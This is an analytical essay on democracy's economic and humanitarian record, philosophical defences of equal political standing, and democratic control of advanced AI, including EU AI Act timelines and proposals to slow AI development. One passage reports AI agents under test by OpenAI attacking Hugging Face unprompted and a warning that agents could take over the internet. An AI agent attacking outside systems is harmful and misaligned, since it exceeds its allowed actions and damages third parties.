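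Economic crises are also less likely in more democratic countries. Across 163 countries over two centuries, income per head fell in 28.6 per cent of years, and by more than 5 per cent in 8.8 per cent of years. Political scientists at the V-Dem research project score electoral democracy from 0 to 1. In 2019 Venezuela scored 0.23 and Uruguay 0.86. Allowing for income, time trends and lasting national differences, a country with Uruguay's score is 8.5 percentage points less likely to have a year of decline than one with Venezuela's, and 4.8 points less likely to have a fall of more than 5 per cent. The corresponding estimate for average growth is much less secure, and is not statistically significant when the calculation allows for worldwide events in each year.

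Partial democracy seems to bring little of this stability. Growth is about equally volatile at all scores from 0 to 0.5 and becomes much steadier only above 0.5. A regime that holds elections but harasses its opponents may therefore get few of the benefits.

### Singapore and China

Knutsen observes in *Playing the long game* that admirers of autocracy now cite China most often, while earlier writers cited Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea, and others before them Stalin's Soviet Union. Singapore's income per head rose from about $500 in 1965 to about $12,000 in 1990, not adjusted for inflation. China's economy has grown very quickly since its market reforms began in 1978, and hundreds of millions of its people have escaped extreme poverty.

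These successes are real, but they are a poor guide to what a country should expect from autocracy, because autocracies are overrepresented among both the fastest- and the slowest-growing countries. Autocracies made up only about half of all countries in the 1990s and 2000s, but they held 15 of the 20 places on the two decades' lists of the ten fastest-growing countries. They also held 15 of the 20 places on the lists of the ten slowest. They were therefore about three times as likely as other countries to appear in either group.

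The failures include the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the 1990s and Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe in the 2000s. Some countries were among the fastest-growing in one period and the slowest in another. Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of the fastest-growing countries of the 1990s, and falling oil prices helped make it one of the slowest after 2010. Several former Soviet republics grew quickly in the 2000s because their economies had collapsed in the 1990s.

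China's record includes both extremes. The Communist Party, which has presided over growth since 1978, also caused the worst famine of the twentieth century. Mao's death in 1976 opened the way to the reforms, which fits Jones and Olken's finding that an autocracy's course can depend on one person's death. A fair account of the Chinese system has to include both periods, because nobody in 1949 could have chosen the later one without the earlier one.

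A defender of autocracy might reply that a country could copy what made Singapore succeed, above all its competent civil service. Knutsen (2013) offers some support in *Democracy, State Capacity, and Economic Growth*, finding that democracy helped growth in countries with weak states, including those of sub-Saharan Africa, but not in countries with capable ones. State capacity raised growth only in dictatorships. A country with an excellent civil service may therefore lose little average growth by being an autocracy.

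An autocracy with a good civil service would still have less protection against a bad ruler than a democracy. Autocracies with impartial civil services or strong legislatures show little sign of steadier growth than other autocracies. A later ruler can dismantle a good civil service, and people who object cannot vote to stop it. Rapid growth also doesn't require autocracy. Botswana has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, and its economy was among the fastest-growing in the world for several decades.

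### Famine

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Amartya Sen made the best-known claim about democracy and disaster, that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. People often starve even when their country has enough food, because they can't afford it or it doesn't reach them, so a government that acts in time can usually prevent a famine with wages, cash or grain. Sen argued that a free press tells the government where people are going hungry, and that opposition parties and elections give it a reason to respond.

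India is his main example. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed between two and three million people. Since independence in 1947, India has had severe droughts but no famine on that scale. During the 1973 drought in Maharashtra, public works employed about five million people at their peak, and the wages let them buy food that traders and the government brought in.

In China, Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, which forced peasants into communes and moved many of them from farming to making steel. Local officials competed to falsely report record harvests, and the state used their figures to decide how much grain to collect. According to Sen, at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Most estimates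 of the deaths between 1958 and 1961 range from 15 to 45 million.

Secrecy here kept the leaders from learning how bad things were and protected them from the people who did know. The cautious argument would lead us to expect both dangers.

Equal votes are only part of what protects people from famine. Sen pointed out that famines rarely strike more than a tenth of a population, so the victims are usually too few to outvote everyone else. They depend on journalists to publicise their suffering and on other citizens to care about it.

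Sen himself raised the most serious objection, which is that democratic India tolerated chronic hunger and disease. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze compared India's death rate in the 1980s, 12 per thousand, with China's, 7 per thousand. Applied to India's 781 million people in 1986, the difference came to

781 million × 0.005 ≈ 3.9 million deaths a year.

At that rate, India's higher ordinary death rate caused more deaths every eight years than China's entire famine, which they estimate killed nearly 30 million people. Voters and newspapers respond more to a sudden disaster than to children who die of diarrhoea every year. The comparison shows that a democracy can avoid a disaster like China's famine and still let more people die. It doesn't show that autocracy is better at preventing ordinary deaths, because China's advantage came largely from its emphasis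 on basic health care and schooling, which many other autocracies neglected.

Some later researchers have also disputed whether democracies always avoid famine. One estimate puts excess deaths in the Maharashtra drought at about 130,000, despite the public works. The 1974 famine in Bangladesh, a year after a multi-party election, killed 1.5 million people by the highest estimates. Perhaps 250,000 people starved in southern Sudan in 1988 under an elected government, though civil war had prevented voting in many constituencies there. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 also had food crises under elected governments, but far fewer people died.

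Sen's defenders can say that these countries were not functioning democracies. That is reasonable for Sudan, where many of the victims had no vote. But if a famine counts as proof that a democracy isn't functioning, no evidence could refute Sen's claim. It is safer to claim only that no long-established democracy with a free press has had a famine that killed a million people.

### COVID-19 and speed

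The COVID-19 pandemic tested how quickly governments could act. Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues (2020) studied when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, closed schools and imposed other restrictions in the spring of 2020. The more strongly democratic countries acted later and were more likely to follow other countries. Since almost all OECD members are democracies, the study compares stronger democracies with weaker ones and provides little evidence about dictatorships.

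Carl Benedikt Frey and colleagues (2020) studied Covid lockdowns in more than a hundred countries. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but for a lockdown of the same strictness, people in democracies reduced their travel by about 20 per cent more. A quick order may therefore achieve less if people don't trust the government that issued it. The data came from mobile phones and did not cover China, the autocracy with the most famous response.

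China's response to COVID-19 shows that a government can impose restrictions quickly yet be slow to act on early warnings. It closed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, three days after confirming publicly that the virus spread between people. But on 3 January the police had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor, for warning his colleagues about the disease. Shengjie Lai and colleagues (2020) estimated that introducing the measures three weeks earlier would have cut China's cases by 95 per cent by the end of February. A freer flow of information might have saved some of that time, though nobody knows how much.

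Autocracies at first seemed to fare better than democracies in the COVID-19 pandemic, judging by reported deaths. Guilhem Cassan and Milan Van Steenvoort (2021) found that the difference in deaths largely disappeared once they allowed for countries' pre-pandemic characteristics. For example, democracies tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was much more dangerous to old people.

Governments also undercounted Covid deaths. Researchers can get around this by estimating excess deaths, the number above what is expected in a normal year. Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper (2022) found that official figures fell further short of excess deaths in autocracies than in democracies. The World Health Organization put Russia's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at more than three times the reported number. But poor record-keeping can hide deaths as effectively as censorship. The WHO's estimate for India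 was nearly ten times the official count, though the Indian government disputed that estimate.

Neither democracies nor autocracies consistently had fewer excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. New Zealand, a democracy, closed its borders early and had almost no excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while the United States had more than 900,000. China also had very few until it abruptly dropped its restrictions in December 2022. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the following two months. Keeping the restrictions too long and then dropping them overnight led to many deaths, but relative to population, that estimate is about half the American toll for 2020 and 2021.

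### Problems of measurement

Three difficulties affect nearly all of these comparisons. One is that countries don't become democracies at random. Researchers can allow for income, age and past growth, but they may miss something else that leads a country both to democratise and to prosper. They can also allow for too much. Many older studies of growth held schooling, inflation or political stability constant, and if democracy improves those things, such studies leave out part of its benefit.

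Autocracies may also report false figures. The economist Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth with changes in night-time light detected by satellites, and concluded that autocracies may overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent. Real growth of 4 per cent could then appear as 5.4 per cent. Such false reporting makes autocracies look better on average. It also exaggerates how widely their growth varies, because it inflates the high figures. But inflating every figure by 35 per cent could not explain why the standard deviation of their growth was twice that of democracies from 1990 to 2009. The worst cases may also be missing from the data, since countries such as North Korea publish few figures or none.

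The results also depend on how democracy is defined. Acemoglu and colleagues count a country as democratic if one leading index rates it at least "partially free" and another gives it a positive score. In 2021 V-Dem reclassified India as an "electoral autocracy", while Freedom House, which publishes one of those two indices, only lowered it to "partly free". India's uncounted deaths could therefore count against either democracy or autocracy, depending on the index. In Eberhardt's main results, the average gain in income from democracy ranges from about 7 to 12 per cent across four definitions, even though two of the alternatives agree with Acemoglu and colleagues' classification in over 90 per cent of cases.

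### The third and fourth premises

The third premise of the cautious argument is that equal power limits very bad results. Economic collapses and mass famines have been rarer in electoral democracies, and the evidence on growth holds within countries as well as between them. This supports the premise more strongly than any evidence about average growth. But the democracies in these studies combine competitive elections, civil liberties and limits on leaders, which usually arrive together, so the studies can't show how much of the protection comes from equal power. Sen attributes much of it to newspapers and opposition parties, and the volatility of half-democratic regimes suggests that votes achieve little without them. The premise also holds better for sudden harms than for chronic ones, as India's death rate showed.

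According to the fourth premise, equal power slows decisions and gives up some of the best results. The evidence that it slows decisions is moderate. Among rich countries, the more democratic ones acted later in the pandemic, but nobody has shown that democracies as a group lost more lives as a result. Constitutions with emergency powers can reduce the delay. The evidence that democracies give up some of the best results is clearer. Of the nine cases between 1990 and 2009 in which a country grew by more than 10 per cent a year over a decade, eight were in autocracies. On average, however, democracy doesn't seem to have reduced growth, and it may have increased it.

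In those two decades, an autocracy was about 5 percentage points more likely than a democracy to have a decade of growth above 10 per cent a year, and 21 points more likely to have a decade of decline. These differences are only a rough guide to what would happen if a country changed its system, because autocracies differ from democracies in other ways too. At those odds, autocracy would appeal only to people who valued an extraordinary boom at least about four times as highly as they feared a decade of decline. An existing democracy has a further reason for caution, because the 2026 comparison of similar countries provides stronger evidence of lasting losses after a turn to autocracy than of gains after a turn to democracy.

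## Whether democracy matters apart from its results

Growth rates and death tolls help us judge democracy's results, but not whether an equal vote is valuable in itself. Philosophers test whether it is by imagining a case in which an undemocratic government produces better results in every respect.

### The perfect ruler

Suppose that a country has a wise and good ruler, and everyone knows it. She governs better than any electorate could, she will never change, and nobody can remove her. The ruler could be a person or, as some now suggest, an AI system. In the opening example of the single ruler, *p* is now 1, so the ruler yields 10 and democracy only 2. The cautious argument gives no reason to object to her, because people know she will rule well and there is no disaster to guard against. Popper's power of dismissal would be worthless because nobody would have cause to use it. If there is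 still something wrong with her rule, democracy has value apart from its results.

Many people feel that subjects lose something under a ruler they can't remove, even one who governs well. Valentini, in *Justice, Disagreement, and Democracy*, remarks that few would call a society under a wise sovereign fully just, even if it shared out its resources fairly. This reaction deserves some suspicion, because everything people know about irremovable rulers comes from real ones, and they can't easily set that knowledge aside when they imagine a wise one. The reaction would count for more if somebody could explain what the subjects have lost.

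Equality is a more promising reason than freedom to value democracy apart from its results. The obvious argument from freedom is that citizens of a democracy rule themselves, while the ruler's subjects live by her decisions. But outvoted citizens also live by other people's decisions, and in a country of millions a single vote almost never changes the result. Everyone would live under decisions they had accepted only if those decisions were unanimous, and Buchanan and Tullock explained why reaching unanimity would take too much time and effort. Estlund therefore describes democracy as "a particular pattern of subjection", in which each citizen is subject to all the citizens together. This pattern is roughly symmetrical, and the ruler's subjects would lack that symmetry even if they had voted her into office. John Locke thought a people could choose a monarchy by majority vote, but those who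 voted against it and everyone born later would still have a master they never chose.

### A fair compromise

Peter Singer's 1973 argument begins with disagreement. Suppose the owners of the block of flats share a garden. One wants a car park, another wants a playground, and a third wants to leave it alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Singer thinks that people who insist on their own plan are in a sense claiming to be dictator over something they share. These claims can't all succeed. If each owner gives up the claim to decide alone, on condition that the others do too, they can vote with an equal say. They have all conceded the same amount, and the vote respects each person's view of what to do. The perfect ruler, by contrast, keeps her claim to decide alone and leaves everyone else without a say.

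But people also disagree about procedures. One owner wants a majority vote, another wants a two-thirds rule, and a third wants the architect on the second floor to decide. If fairness requires a vote whenever people disagree, they must first vote on how to vote, and before that on how to hold that vote, without end. Singer's defenders can stop the regress by insisting that an equal say is right whatever the owners think. But then they overrule the owner who sincerely prefers the architect, which offers little compromise with that owner's view. They also overrule supporters of the perfect ruler, who deny that her claim to decide is only equal to everyone else's.

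### Seeing that one is an equal

Thomas Christiano's argument, developed in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), has three premises:

- Everyone's interests deserve equal advancement, or at least an equal opportunity for it.
- People are often mistaken and biased about their own interests and other people's.
- People have a fundamental interest in being able to see that their society treats them as equals.

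Suppose a health ministry closes a rural hospital. It may have weighed every patient's interests equally, but the rural patients can't check this, and they have reason to suspect that officials who live in the capital understand the capital's needs better. No division of the budget would look equal to everybody, because people disagree about what a fair share is. An equal vote is much easier to check. Christiano concludes that, where people disagree this much, only equal power over the decision lets everyone see that they count as equals. By the same argument, a majority may not take away a minority's votes or basic liberties, because that would openly treat its members as inferiors.

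This is an objection to the perfect ruler only if her subjects can't all see that she treats them as equals. If they can, she satisfies Christiano's third premise without giving anyone a vote. But such knowledge may be impossible in a society like ours. Valentini distinguishes two kinds of reasonable disagreement about justice. In thin disagreement, people make conflicting claims but agree on what would make a claim true. They might all accept, for example, that the best tax system is the one that leaves the poorest tenth best off, and argue only about which system that is. A proven expert could settle the argument, and Valentini thinks democracy then has only instrumental value, if any. In thick disagreement, people also disagree about what would make a claim true. However well a ruler served one idea of justice, many of her subjects would think she was pursuing the wrong aim. Valentini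 thinks that thick disagreement pervades real politics, and that where it exists, justice itself requires that everyone have an equal say. If she is right, a ruler whom everyone knows to be good could exist only in a society much less divided than any we know.

The most damaging objection is that majority rule, which defenders of equal power usually favour, can leave a minority permanently outvoted. Members of such a minority can see that their votes count as much as anyone else's, but also that this never does them any good. Christiano's limits would protect their basic rights, but they could still lose every decision about schools, roads and public jobs. It is hard to believe that they would see their society as treating them as equals.

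### Standing above others

Kolodny (2023) argues that much political thought rests on a concern to avoid relations of inferiority, in which some people stand above others. In articles from 2014, he identified three such relations. One person may have more power than another, or more authority, meaning that the other will mostly obey. A person may also attract more consideration, a kind of regard that is appropriate either for everyone or for no one.

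Kolodny gives special weight to power over the use of force because it usually determines who gets the other powers. An employer can bully staff only as far as the law allows, and whoever controls the law can change that limit. He thinks an inequality is less objectionable if people can leave it, or if they all have equal influence over its terms. Patients can change doctors, but few people can easily leave their state, so he concludes that they need equal influence over what it does. The perfect ruler fails this test however gently she governs, because she alone controls the use of force and her subjects cannot leave.

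Philip Pettit reaches a similar verdict by appealing to freedom. He holds that people are free only if nobody can interfere with them at will, even somebody who never would. *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (Arneson 2019) discusses a troll under a bridge who could stop people crossing but is firmly resolved not to. By Pettit's standard, the troll still dominates them. Kolodny prefers to speak of inferiority. According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), Kolodny thinks that people who are nobody's inferiors also escape rule by another's will, but he denies that the two ideals are equivalent.

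Arneson objects that a concern for social equality could sometimes favour a single ruler over democracy. A ruler might use her power to make all her subjects relate to one another as equals, so that no employer, husband or landlord can dominate anybody. In a version of mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, by contrast, Catholics keep the vote and free speech, but a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate them in many ways. The ruler's society has one enormous inequality, between her and everyone else, while inequality runs through daily life in the second society. Kolodny could reply that equal influence over the laws makes the second hierarchy less objectionable, but Arneson thinks no sane weighting of social equality could rate that society well. A better reply might be that each subject can still object to being under the ruler, however equal the subjects are with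 one another.

Elected governments pose a further difficulty, because a prime minister has far more power over the police than a bus driver does. Voters can dismiss the prime minister, but until they do, the prime minister has a great deal of power.

*What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives good reasons to prefer elected representatives to oligarchs or hereditary monarchs, but that the wide discretion representatives have between elections is hard to justify to people who care about equality. If so, the objection to the perfect ruler also applies, though less strongly, to every parliament.

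### Power as a tool

Instrumentalists think the ruler's subjects have lost nothing that matters. Arneson treats a political regime as a tool that people should judge by its consequences, according to impartial moral principles. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly wrote that democracy is justified "only if it leads, by and large, to good government". *Authority, Equality and Democracy* quotes this remark to dispute it.

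Arneson argues that a vote gives each voter a small share of power over everyone else, and that power over other people is justified only if it protects their interests or rights. Nobody is therefore entitled to a vote regardless of how it affects others. By the same reasoning, experts have no right to rule. Arneson points out that experts might make better laws and still leave people worse off, if having the vote makes citizens more public-spirited and willing to co-operate.

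He illustrates the view with five strangers stranded on a steep mountain, who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers with good records as guides. The other two know nothing about mountains but demand an equal say. Arneson sides with the three, who would be protecting everyone on the rope from the novices' mistakes. He considers two replies:

- The danger may be so great that it hides a weak right to a say. Arneson answers that the stakes in politics are very high too, so a weak right would also lose there. Even if a mistake meant only broken bones or an extra night in the cold, he would see no such right.
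- People may accept in an emergency what they would not accept for life. Arneson answers by making the mountain so tall that the five spend their whole lives descending it.

Neither answer removes a weakness in the example. All five want to get down safely, so their disagreement is thin in Valentini's sense. On a lifelong descent they would also have to decide whether to press on or stop to raise children, and how much to risk for a companion who can no longer walk. Skill with ropes doesn't settle such questions. Arneson would say that they still have better and worse answers, but he admits that nobody has any idea how to construct a neutral test for competence about values.

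According to the encyclopedia, Steven Wall (2007) supports instrumentalism by arguing that the other values people commonly cite do not justify democracy, which leaves only its results. This argument works only if he has considered every other value that might justify democracy. Riker concluded from the theorems about voting that no democratic procedure can be fair in itself. Ronald Dworkin argued that equal political power is not a coherent aim, because people who argue well and take part eagerly will always have more influence, though he later moved away from a purely instrumental view. Even if equality can't justify democracy alone, it may still strengthen the case from results.

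### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, raises a different problem for the view that fairness is enough. A country could choose its candidates in the usual way and then pick the winner at random instead of holding a vote. This would save the cost of campaigns, televised debates and polling day. Nobody could affect the outcome, so everyone's chance of affecting it would be equal. Estlund finds this impossible to accept. He suggests that people want a procedure to take account of everyone's views partly because they expect those views to be fairly intelligent, or at least better than chance.

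Singer could answer that deciding by coin toss disregards people's opinions, whereas giving everyone an equal say respects them. Drawing one ballot at random avoids that objection, but most people would probably still reject it because a widely detested candidate could win, which is an objection to its results. The coin toss is less of a problem for Kolodny because, as Arneson explains, Kolodny's ideal requires equal influence, and people have equal influence if none of them has any. Kolodny can then appeal to results to choose elections over lotteries.

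Estlund's own answer, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, combines results with fairness. He compares democracy to a jury trial. When a properly run trial ends in a conviction, the jailer has a duty to hold the prisoner even if the jury was wrong. He would have no such duty if the court had drawn the verdict from a hat. Evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make correct verdicts more likely, and this gives even mistaken verdicts moral force, within limits. The same is true of laws, so a citizen whose taxes are somewhat higher than justice allows should still pay them if a sound democratic process set them.

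For Estlund, then, a procedure must do better than chance and be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Qualified points of view exclude those of the crazy and the vicious but include those of many people who are mistaken. Democracy has authority if it is the most accurate procedure that is acceptable in this sense. The acceptability condition, which he also uses against epistocracy, would exclude a wise ruler whose wisdom some reasonable people doubted. But nobody doubts the ruler's wisdom in the test case, so Estlund's view would seem to favour her, since she would be both acceptable and more accurate than an election. His objection to unequal power depends on reasonable doubt about who deserves it, while Kolodny's would remain even if nobody had any doubt.

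### How equal standing changes the trade-off

For an instrumentalist, time spent on procedure is worthwhile only if it improves the decision or, as Mill thought, the people who take part. Non-instrumentalists can regard some of that time as part of what democracy secures, though they disagree about which. Singer's compromise needs enough time for everyone to have an equal say, but bargaining with a holdout adds nothing to it. Kolodny's ideal may need more time because it covers informal influence as well as votes, and people who work long hours or have little confidence will have less of that influence unless somebody makes room for them. For Estlund, public debate resembles a jury's deliberation. He thinks democracy's authority depends on its tendency to decide well, and he accepts that a mostly selfish and uninformed electorate would lack that tendency. Cutting the debate to save time could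 therefore weaken people's duty to obey the result.

The opening example can include a value for equal standing. Let *e* be what it is worth, in the same units as the other benefits. Democracy now yields 2 + *e*, and people should prefer the single ruler only if

40*p* − 30 > 2 + *e*, which means *p* > (32 + *e*)/40.

The last column of the table supposes that a good ruler yields 50 instead of 10, which changes the divisor from 40 to 80.

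| Value of equal standing (*e*) | Chance of a good ruler must exceed, if she yields 10 | Same, if she yields 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 4 | 90% | 45% |
| 8 | No chance is high enough | 50% |
| 12 | No chance is high enough | 55% |

If equal standing is worth 8 or more, then on the original figures even a ruler who is certain to be good is not worth choosing over democracy. But if a good ruler could do five times as much good, it would be worth taking a considerable risk of getting a bad one. So placing a finite value on equality can justify keeping democracy when the alternative is a modestly better ruler, but not when it is a vastly better one.

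Philosophers disagree about whether such an exchange is legitimate. Arneson would set *e* at zero, and he adds that even if hierarchy were slightly bad in itself, the stakes in choosing a government would outweigh it. Singer thought fair compromise gave people a strong but not absolute reason to obey laws they opposed, so a large enough gain or loss could outweigh it. For Christiano, people may pursue their other aims only within the limits set by public equality, though it is not the whole of justice. Estlund also sets a limit, since he holds that no gain in accuracy can justify a procedure that is unacceptable to reasonable people. Arneson reads Kolodny as drawn to a similar view, in which social equality first rules out some options and the remaining ones are then judged by their results.

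Strict limits are hardest to defend when the results differ enormously. Suppose an elected government would let a million people die in a famine that the perfect ruler would prevent. Anyone who would accept her for that reason accepts that results can outweigh equal standing. Many of the same people would probably refuse her if she would only raise yearly growth by a tenth of a percentage point, because they think equal standing matters more than a gain that small. They can't treat equality as worthless or as more important than any result, so they have to say how large a gain would be enough.

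## Democratic control over advanced AI

How much people should give up for equal standing depends partly on what the power in question can do. A few companies now make decisions about advanced AI that affect people all over the world, most of whom have no say. Politicians, campaigners and the companies respond by calling for the "democratisation" of AI, but they use the word for several aims that can conflict.

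### Access and control

In 2023 Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, distinguished four meanings.

| What spreads | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Microsoft plans to put AI into every application |
| Development | Stability AI lets anyone download and modify its image generator |
| Profits | An AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed, say, 1 per cent of world output |
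| Control | Voters or a citizens' assembly decide which AI systems companies may release |

The first three are forms of access, and Seger and colleagues argue that access is not good in itself. A tool for discovering drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but other people can easily adapt it to find new poisons. A public that controlled AI might restrict such a tool, as governments restrict some medicines. Seger and colleagues give priority to control because whether wider access is desirable depends on what the people affected want.

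Democratic control also has to come before a model is released, because access can be impossible to withdraw. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them about a week later. Voters cannot recall weights that people have already copied, so a company that publishes them openly makes a decision that later electorates cannot reverse.

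### The case for control

Much of the risk from AI falls on people who did not choose to take it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The damage was small, but Dario Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, so he knows the technology well but has a commercial interest in how people see it. Even if he exaggerates, such harms are external costs in Buchanan and Tullock's sense. Seger and colleagues compare them to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which followed a series of cost-cutting decisions at BP.

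People also disagree about what AI should do. An engineer may know better than anyone how often a model fails a safety test, but that knowledge doesn't settle how many failures are acceptable, or whether a model should put a user's freedom above their safety.

Finally, only a few companies hold the power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei listing AI companies themselves among the dangers, because they control the data centres, have the most expertise and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he has also said that he and other heads of AI companies should not be the ones to set the limits on AI. The first premise of the cautious argument applies here, because nobody can reliably tell which company's leaders would use such power well, or who will succeed them.

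The same premise applies to governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warns that a government could use AI to analyse every citizen's private life, or could command automated weapons that carry out even illegal orders. Giving an elected government sole control of AI might therefore help it escape later elections. Bagg's argument about capture supports dividing control among a legislature, courts, regulators and companies, so that none of them can use the technology unchecked.

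### Himmelreich's objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) he makes five objections:

- The demand rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a genuine need to make power legitimate.
- It duplicates existing ways of governing.
- Participation uses a lot of time and money, which leads to injustices of its own.
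- Participants can overlook important moral considerations.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand.

The first two objections are strong for ordinary uses of AI. A bank that uses software to assess loans is already subject to regulators, courts and laws against discrimination, and a public meeting about the software would add little. The objections are weaker for the most capable models. A company whose tests can damage outsiders' computers has power over people who never dealt with it, and few existing laws were written to cover such tests.

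A random sample of citizens can study a question at a small fraction of what it would cost to involve everyone, which partly answers the objection about cost. *Democratic AI is Possible* adds that companies would find such processes much cheaper than forced break-ups or a loss of public trust. That may persuade companies, but organisers would still have to pay participants properly so that people such as care workers could afford to miss a shift.

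The fourth objection applies to almost any way of deciding. A citizens' assembly may overlook people in other countries, but so may a company's board. Random selection reduces this risk by bringing in people with different lives, though a small or unpopular group still needs legal rights that the assembly can't remove.

Himmelreich proposes improving the democratic quality of government's administrative and executive parts rather than adding participation. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, quotes his criticisms with approval but concludes that participation needs real authority behind it. A well-run regulator that answers to parliament would satisfy Himmelreich and still be a form of democratic control. His objections therefore count much more against involving the public in every decision about AI than against letting elected bodies make the largest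 ones.

### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow elected bodies can be.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 40 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
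| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as software for hiring | 80 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 88 |

The last two dates are postponements. The duties for hiring software, for example, were originally due in August 2026.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months from 2024. At the slower rate, it would grow about 50-fold in the 40 months that the AI Act took to enter into force. At the faster rate, it would grow 16-fold during the 16-month postponement. Danger doesn't rise in proportion to task length, but by the time a law takes effect, it may easily describe systems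 that companies have stopped selling.

Some of this time was useful. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission's proposal, which had contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiations. A law passed in the first year would have had no separate rules for the systems that now matter most. Amodei makes a similar point about American proposals in 2023 and 2024, when he thought early rules would probably impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

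Legislators' need to reach agreement was only part of the reason the process was slow. Half of the 80 months before the hiring rules apply come after the law entered into force, because the EU gave companies and standards bodies time to prepare. The EU can also act faster. The postponement took effect about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. But postponing rules is easier than writing them, and the companies that would have had to comply welcomed the delay.

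### Slowing AI development instead

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei who should write Claude's "constitution", the document of principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow. Amodei described three ways to improve such documents: a company can revise its own, outsiders can compare those of different companies, and society as a whole can contribute. He thought legislatures might one day contribute too, but added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." He also thought a section required by law would be too rigid.

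He still supported some legislation. In June he wrote that lawmaking is often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers, and he proposed binding rules modelled on American aviation safety. Independent experts would test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

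In September he also proposed three steps to slow AI development. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He argued that this would give researchers time to make models safer and society time to deliberate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that, because passing laws takes time, companies should set standards together in the meantime.

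Slowing AI progress and passing laws faster have the same effect on how much AI advances while a law is being made. The number of doublings in that period is the time the law takes divided by the doubling time. If a law takes 40 months and the doubling time is four months, there are ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth in METR's measure. To keep the growth to fourfold, lawmakers would have to finish in eight months, or the doubling time would have to rise to 20 months.

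Amodei hopes that slowing AI development would gain "an extra year or two", which is less time than the AI Act took to enter into force. The principles he set out for American legislation in November include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Experts could run tests in that time, but no legislature could pass a major law. Elected bodies would therefore have to decide beforehand what the tests should look for and who can extend the wait.

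A voluntary slowdown also leaves the companies in control of the pace. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety, but it could have chosen one week or none, so the November principles matter more for democratic control than the company's own restraint does. Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state laws.

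Governments have so far been reluctant to accept a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after the September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. But voters can change who considers the question. Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter post *AI* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Voters had many other reasons for that choice, so it doesn't show what they think about AI.

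### Two public consultations

Companies have tried to learn what the public wants from AI without waiting for a legislature to act. In a 2023 exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI model should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's through an online tool called Polis. The organisers kept statements that different groups of voters supported, merged duplicates and turned the result into a constitution. Anthropic trained one experimental model on this constitution and another on the company's own.

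The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, such as age and religion. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

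The experiment shows that ordinary people's principles need not make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence about what Americans want, because participants cast about 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements, or about 34 per statement. If 70 per cent of 34 randomly chosen people approve of a statement, true support could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 85 per cent.

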